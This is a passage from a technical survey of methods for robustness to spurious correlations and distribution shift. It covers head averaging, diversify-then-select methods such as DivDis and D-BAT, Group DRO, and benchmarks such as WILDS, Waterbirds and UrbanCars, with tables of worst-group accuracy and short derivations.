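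The number of classes may be part of the explanation. With two classes, if every head gives the correct label a probability below one half, so does their average. Averaging can then never correct a mistake that all the heads make. With three or more classes it can, as two heads looking at a cow on sand illustrate:

| | Cow | Camel | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that relies on background | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
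| Head that relies on shape | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging two heads can give the right prediction even when both are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) found many such cases in WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one. These corrections contributed significantly to WiSE-FT's accuracy on shifted data.

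This would help explain why averaging diverse models adds so little on CivilComments and CheXpert, which have two classes, and more on Living17 and the ImageNet variants. Camelyon17 also has two classes, so iWildCam and FMoW, which have many, would be better places to look for a benefit. Neither To and colleagues nor Rubinstein and colleagues tested on iWildCam or FMoW. However, the kind of shift also differs between datasets. Waterbirds has one dominant misleading feature, and a head that avoids it does better alone than averaged with heads that rely on it.

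### Learned weights and uneven benefits

A more recent result for averaging on CivilComments comes from November 2026. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined eight fixed language models from different developers, with up to 24 billion parameters each. Their method, RSE, learns one weight per model from labelled data. It looks for the weights $w$ that make the ensemble least fragile, where fragility is the smallest $\kappa$ such that

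$$R(w, q) \; \le \; \tau + \kappa \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } q$$

Here $R(w,q)$ is the ensemble's average loss when the labels occur in proportions $q$, $q_{\text{ref}}$ gives their proportions in the reference data, and $\tau$ is a target for the loss. KL measures how much the two sets of proportions differ. A small $\kappa$ means the loss grows slowly as the label proportions change.

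RSE reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.7% on CivilComments, compared with 57.7% for weights chosen by Group DRO and 56.8% for weights that minimise average loss. In the original WILDS results, a single, much smaller network trained on the task scored about four points lower than RSE with ERM and about ten points higher with Group DRO. RSE protects against changes in the mix of labels, not of identities, so any benefit for the worst-served identity is indirect.

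Equal weights did badly in the most extreme tests by Cetinkaya and colleagues, where every test example belonged to the class on which the models had the lowest mean accuracy. On film reviews with five ratings, the uniform ensemble scored 25.1% and RSE 36.3%. On questions sorted into six types, the scores were 61.7% and 72.0%. Choosing the class this way is designed to expose a weakness that the models share, which equal weights do not correct.

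Ordinary ensembles can also help some groups more than others, as Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* for groups defined by attributes such as age, gender and race. An ensemble that raises average accuracy may therefore not improve accuracy on the worst group. The ImageNet results for SED are all averages, so they cannot rule this out.

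Other recent work has returned to selection. *ProME* (2026), a group-robust method tested on CivilComments, freezes each candidate network and fits a new group-balanced last layer to it, which changes how the candidates compare. The CheXpert results suggest a possible reason, since two models can differ by 34 points in worst-group accuracy and rebalancing the last layer can remove nearly all of the difference.

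## What changes in real distribution shifts

DivDis and D-BAT do well on Waterbirds-CC, but DivDis helped little on X-rays of patients without a drain, and HyRe gained nothing on most of WILDS. This is probably due in part to differences between the shifts. In Waterbirds-CC, two simple rules fit the source labels, but only one works on the target. Few shifts in WILDS look like that, although researchers disagree about whether benchmarks of this kind test for misleading features at all.

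### Four conditions for a gain

The theory and the controlled tests suggest that diversify-then-select should beat ERM when four conditions hold:

1. Only a few features compete to explain the labels, because a handful of heads can represent only a handful of rules.
2. Each of these features predicts the source labels almost perfectly. If the misleading one fails often enough, ERM can learn from the source data not to rely on it.
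3. The unlabelled target data contain new combinations of the features, such as cows on sand.
4. One candidate is right throughout the target, because selection keeps a single head.

Waterbirds-CC meets all four by design. The table shows which of them CXR-14 and the five WILDS datasets meet. An answer is marked "measured" if published scores or the dataset's design settle it, and "inferred" if it is a judgement based on what the data contain.

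| Dataset | Few competing features | Each fits the source | New combinations in the target | One candidate right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-14 | One known shortcut, the drain (measured); others likely (inferred) | Partly: ERM does much better when a drain is visible (measured) | Yes, because researchers chose the images that way (measured) | Not found: AUC of 0.737 without a drain (measured) |
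| Camelyon17 | Unclear: stain, scanner and patients may all matter (inferred) | Unclear: no known misleading rule (inferred) | New staining, more than a new mix of old stains (inferred) | Nearly: 93.1% with one model (measured) |
| CivilComments | No: eight identities (measured) | No strong link between identity and label (measured) | No: every group occurs in the source (measured) | Not found: 72.9% in the worst group with LISA (measured) |
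| Amazon | No: many writing habits (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) | New users (measured), perhaps new combinations (inferred) | Doubtful: users may rate the same words differently (inferred) |
| FMoW | No: many regional differences (inferred) | Unlikely (inferred) | Later years, but no reversed correlation (inferred) | Not found: 52.3% in the worst region with DA-MergeLoRA (measured) |
| iWildCam | No: 243 training cameras, each with its own scene (inferred) | Partly: a scene may reveal which species is usual there (inferred) | New scenes, but no official unlabelled target images (measured) | Not found: macro F1 of 48.6 with L2C (measured) |

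CXR-14 comes closest, but it meets the third condition only because Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images. The FMoW entry follows the benchmark paper *Spawrious* (2023), which describes the shift in FMoW's test images as one in time that does not reverse the training correlations.

The third column also reflects a distinction that *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) takes from an earlier benchmark, OoDBench+. In a correlation shift, such as cows on sand, a misleading correlation changes or reverses in the target. In a diversity shift, the target inputs come from a region that the source never covered. A new stain or camera is mostly a diversity shift. Disagreement between heads is better suited to correlation shifts, because it cannot give the heads an ability they all lack.

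Two studies of other methods support the second condition. Zhou and colleagues trained models on coloured digits, where colour was the misleading feature. With 500 training examples, ERM scored 13 points below a model given the digits in grey. With 2,000 examples, the gap was only 3 points, so any special method had little to gain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data. Methods designed for new domains beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance after the correlation flipped. Even then, they did far worse than an ordinary model trained without the artificial correlation.

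### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang and colleagues describe an input $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label $y$, and its attributes $a$, such as the background of a photograph or the identity that a comment mentions. Bayes' rule then splits a classifier's prediction into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

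The first factor stays the same in source and target. Changes in the other two produce four basic types of shift:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes with one label in the source but not in the target. Most source cows stand on grass.
- In attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer in the source than others. Few photographs show snow, whatever the animal.
- In class imbalance, some labels are rare. There are few camels on any background.
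- In attribute generalization, the target contains attributes that are absent from the source. No source photograph shows snow at all.

Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by dividing the mutual information between attribute and label by the average of their entropies. The result is 1 when the correlation is complete and 0 when the attribute and label are independent. For a dataset with equal numbers of cows and camels, where the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs, the result is 0.71.

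"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. Six of the datasets combine several types of shift, and the rest have one each. They include MIMICNotes, where a model predicts death from clinical notes, and MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays. In the hardest setting, no method had attribute labels for training or validation, so methods such as Group DRO could target only the worst-performing class. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

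| Dataset | Only type of shift | ERM | Group DRO | CRT | DFR | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| MIMICNotes | class imbalance | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
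| Living17 | unseen attributes | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 33.1 |

Under attribute imbalance, no method beat ERM by more than 0.4 points, but under class imbalance, several quite different methods gained three points or more.

CRT improves on ERM on Living17, which seems to be an exception to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that no method makes progress on unseen attributes. The gain cannot come from balancing the classes, because they are all the same size and the methods that only reweight classes score exactly the same as ERM, 27.7%. To and colleagues later listed 48.0% for ERM on this dataset, so the baseline depends heavily on the training set-up.

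A separate experiment compared balancing the data for the whole feature extractor with balancing it only for the last layer. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, with datasets grouped by their dominant type of shift.

| What uses balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
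| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, ERM's features were evidently good enough for a better last layer to use. That is encouraging for methods that put several heads on a shared network. Some of the 8.1 points may come from correcting class imbalance, since Waterbirds and CelebA have both problems. On MetaShift, which has only the spurious correlation, CRT gained one point.

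Yang and colleagues classify both CivilComments and CheXpert as having a mixture of attribute and class imbalance, without a spurious correlation. If they are right, diversify-then-select methods have no choice to make between an identity rule and a toxicity rule in CivilComments, or between a demographic rule and a disease rule in CheXpert. But the classification is a matter of degree, because a weak link between identity and toxicity can still harm some groups.

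Camelyon17 tests on a new hospital, Amazon on new users and iWildCam on new cameras. These shifts most closely resemble unseen attributes, where balanced training did not help. FMoW combines new years with an imbalance between regions.

The type of shift also affects selection. On CivilComments, stopping training at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced the gap to 3.2 points. On CheXpert, the corresponding gaps were 30.9 and 0.4 points. DivDis selects the head with the highest overall accuracy on its queried labels, so under class imbalance it could select the wrong head even with plenty of labels.

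### How many rules fit the source data

Real photographs may contain many misleading features. Suppose that there are $k$ of them, that they and the true feature each take two values, and that all of them predict every source label. The source then contains only two of the $2^{k+1}$ possible combinations. Each of the others could get either label, so the number of rules that fit the source perfectly is

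$$2^{\,2^{k+1}-2}$$

| Misleading features | Combinations absent from the source | Rules that use a single feature | All rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 64 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 | about 1.07 billion |

Two heads can cover both single-feature rules in the top row. Five heads would be enough for the bottom row if networks learned only single-feature rules, but they often learn mixtures. Selection also becomes harder. Correctly labeling one example of each absent combination is enough to identify the true rule, but this takes two labels in the top row and 30 in the bottom row, and an expert would also have to find the examples.

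Label noise makes it harder to say which rules fit. Let $\rho$ be the share of source photographs on which the background rule and the animal rule agree, and let a share $\eta$ of the labels be wrong at random. The animal rule then has an error of $\eta$, and the background rule has an error of

$$\eta + (1-\rho)(1-2\eta)$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 photographs with $\rho = 0.95$. A network that follows either rule has to memorise the photographs that rule gets wrong to fit every label.

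| Wrong labels | Exceptions to the animal rule | Exceptions to the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 |
| 20% | 200 | 230 |
| 30% | 300 | 320 |

Without label noise, the animal rule fits clearly better than the background rule. With 20% noise, the background rule needs only 15% more exceptions, so training a large network favors neither rule strongly. Noise makes it easier for both rules to count as near-optimal, which diversification requires, but it also admits many useless rules. If a developer accepts any rule within three percentage points of the lowest achievable error, a candidate can contradict the animal rule on up to 3% of the source data when the labels are clean, 5% with 20% noise and 15% with 40% noise.

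Noise in the target labels also makes selection harder. If the better of two heads is right on 90% of disputed inputs, three clean labels identify it with at least 95% probability. If 20% of the labels are wrong, that head appears right on only 74% of disputed inputs, and reaching the same probability takes 11 labels.

### When one shortcut replaces another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when a method deals with only one of two misleading features. It introduces UrbanCars, a set of images of a car on a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25%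 of the images.

The table shows how Group DRO performed when it had labels for the background, the object or both. The last three columns give the percentage-point drop in accuracy from images with the training mix to images where a cue does not match the car.

| Method and labels | Accuracy, training mix | Drop: background misleads | Drop: object misleads | Drop: both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
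| ERM | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When Group DRO was given only background labels, it relied less on the background, but the harm from misleading objects more than doubled. The reverse happened when it was given only object labels.

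Methods that infer the shortcut from ERM's mistakes had a similar problem. After one pass through the data, ERM relied mainly on the background, and after two passes it relied about equally on background and object. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. When the first model had trained for one pass, JTT reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. When the first model had trained for two passes, the background drop was 23.3 points and the object drop was 5.3. D-BAT may be similarly sensitive, since its second model contradicts whatever the first has learned, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

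They also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP had the same weakness to a lesser degree, although it was not trained on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues' own remedy resembles diversify-then-select. Their Last Layer Ensemble trains one head for each known type of change, such as altered backgrounds or added watermarks. Another classifier estimates which change is present in an image and weights the heads accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drop when both cues mislead fell to 5.9 points. Selection was important on ImageNet, where averaging the heads equally increased the drop caused by the watermark from 6.2 to 17.8 points. But the method works only for types of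 shortcut that the developer already knows about and can alter in the training images.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear model. If a feature matches the label with probability $p$, its strength is $s = \log(p/(1-p))$. An image is classified correctly when

$$s_{\text{true}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0$$

The sums run over the shortcuts the model still uses. Training on edited images in which a shortcut varies at random removes that shortcut from both sums.

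Suppose that the animal can be identified correctly in 90% of the source photographs ($s = 2.20$), and that background and weather each match it in 95% of them ($s = 2.94$). The table gives the left-hand side for photographs in which the animal itself is clear, so a positive number means a correct answer.

| Misleading in the photograph | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed | Both removed |
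|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background and weather | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Removing the background makes the model fail on photographs where only the weather misleads, because the helpful background had been cancelling out the weather. Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as training removes more shortcuts, though accuracy in particular groups can fall. Training also doesn't need to remove every shortcut. If the true feature were 99% reliable ($s = 4.60$), removing one of the two shortcuts would be enough.

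Deep networks mostly followed the same pattern. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, with eight artificial shortcuts on pictures of cats and dogs, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points in groups where only the other four were misleading.

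The eight shortcuts were also hard to detect from changed predictions. Altering one rarely changed the network's answer because the other seven outweighed it, and a search based on such changes found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the network's score revealed all eight. This suggests a difficulty for DivDis and HyRe, which look for inputs where heads give different answers, because heads that weight many shortcuts somewhat differently could still agree on nearly every image.

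Group-robust training has a related weakness when the list of groups is incomplete. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that any set of two or more groups contains at least one group such that, if it is left out, either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some optimal Group DRO solution treats the omitted group worse than ERM does. On a registry of heart patients, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 89.9% when no group labels were available, below ERM's 93.3%.

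Robust methods can also lose their advantage over ERM when the correlations are more complicated. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared robust methods with ERM on Waterbirds and on the hardest version of the Spawrious benchmark, where several dog breeds share several backgrounds and the pairing changes in the target.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, worst group |
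|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.7 | 54.9 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 35.2 |
| CORAL | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| DANN | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| eX2L (Medina and colleagues' method) | 85.1 to 87.5 | 66.3 |

The Waterbirds gains look especially large because this ERM baseline is unusually weak. On Spawrious, only eX2L clearly beat ERM. This method uses background labels to train a second classifier and penalises the main classifier for relying on the same parts of the image.

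Avoiding shortcuts can reduce accuracy when the shortcuts are still useful. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples of many spurious correlations. As the share of such examples rose, accuracy improved on correlations unseen in training but fell on ordinary images. A target that mixes both kinds of image may therefore have no single best candidate.

### Whether benchmarks test spurious correlation

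The strongest defence of methods such as DivDis is that many benchmarks do not test the problem these methods address. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) start from the common finding that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If models gained source accuracy from features that fail in the target, this relation should weaken or reverse. They derived conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, audited leading datasets, and concluded that most are poor tests of that reliance.

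A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each model uses the background for a share $w$ of photographs and the animal for the rest. The background is right for 95% of source photographs, and the models recognise animals with 85% accuracy everywhere. If the background is right for a share $r$ of the target photographs, accuracy is

$$\text{source} = 0.95\,w + 0.85\,(1-w), \qquad \text{target} = r\,w + 0.85\,(1-w)$$

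| Share classified by background | Source accuracy | Target accuracy, $r = 0.9$ | Target accuracy, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 50% | 90.0 | 87.5 | 67.5 |
| 100% | 95.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 |

When the background still predicts the right animal 90% of the time, using it improves accuracy on both source and target, so a method that avoids this shortcut looks worse than ERM on the benchmark. Using the background lowers accuracy only when it becomes less reliable than the models' recognition of the animal. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, similarly requires the misleading correlation to reverse or weaken sufficiently in the target.

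In WILDS, earlier studies found a strong positive relation between source and target accuracy on FMoW and iWildCam but not on Camelyon17, where models with the same source accuracy can differ widely at the new hospital. HyRe's null results on FMoW and iWildCam are therefore weak evidence about how well it handles spurious correlations. The pattern also fits the large gains of DivDis and D-BAT on Camelyon17. But a weak relation between source and target accuracy can have causes other than spurious correlations, such as random variation between training runs, and SwAV did about as well on Camelyon17 without a disagreement term.

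A positive relation across the whole target can also hide subsets where it reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, which Salaudeen also worked on, such subsets sometimes made up more than half of the target data. The October 2025 preprint describes the overall positive relation as "often" an artifact of mixing different examples, while the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings uses the more cautious "can be". The search for these subsets relies on target labels, so a developer without them could not use it to decide whether diversification is worthwhile.

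Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make target accuracy fall as source accuracy rises. A negative relation between the two accuracies therefore does not by itself show that there is a simple shortcut that a second head could avoid.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) judged some of the benchmarks that do contain spurious correlations invalid and found that the best method differs from one benchmark to another. In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, DFR beat ERM by 20 points on Waterbirds but fell below it on MetaShift.

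The defence explains why a method for spurious correlations might show no gain on WILDS, but it does not show that the method would gain elsewhere. WILDS also represents problems that people face. A conservation group with new cameras needs to know whether DivDis identifies more animals in their images, even if the shift involves no spurious correlation. If most real shifts resemble iWildCam, the benchmark is a good guide to the method's practical value, though a poor test of the theory.

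Salaudeen replies in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that some critical decisions require more robustness to spurious correlations than standard training on very large datasets can guarantee. Salaudeen and colleagues list the few datasets they consider well specified and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. Comparing DivDis and D-BAT with a well-tuned ERM model on such data, with the same target labels for all three, would test the defence directly.
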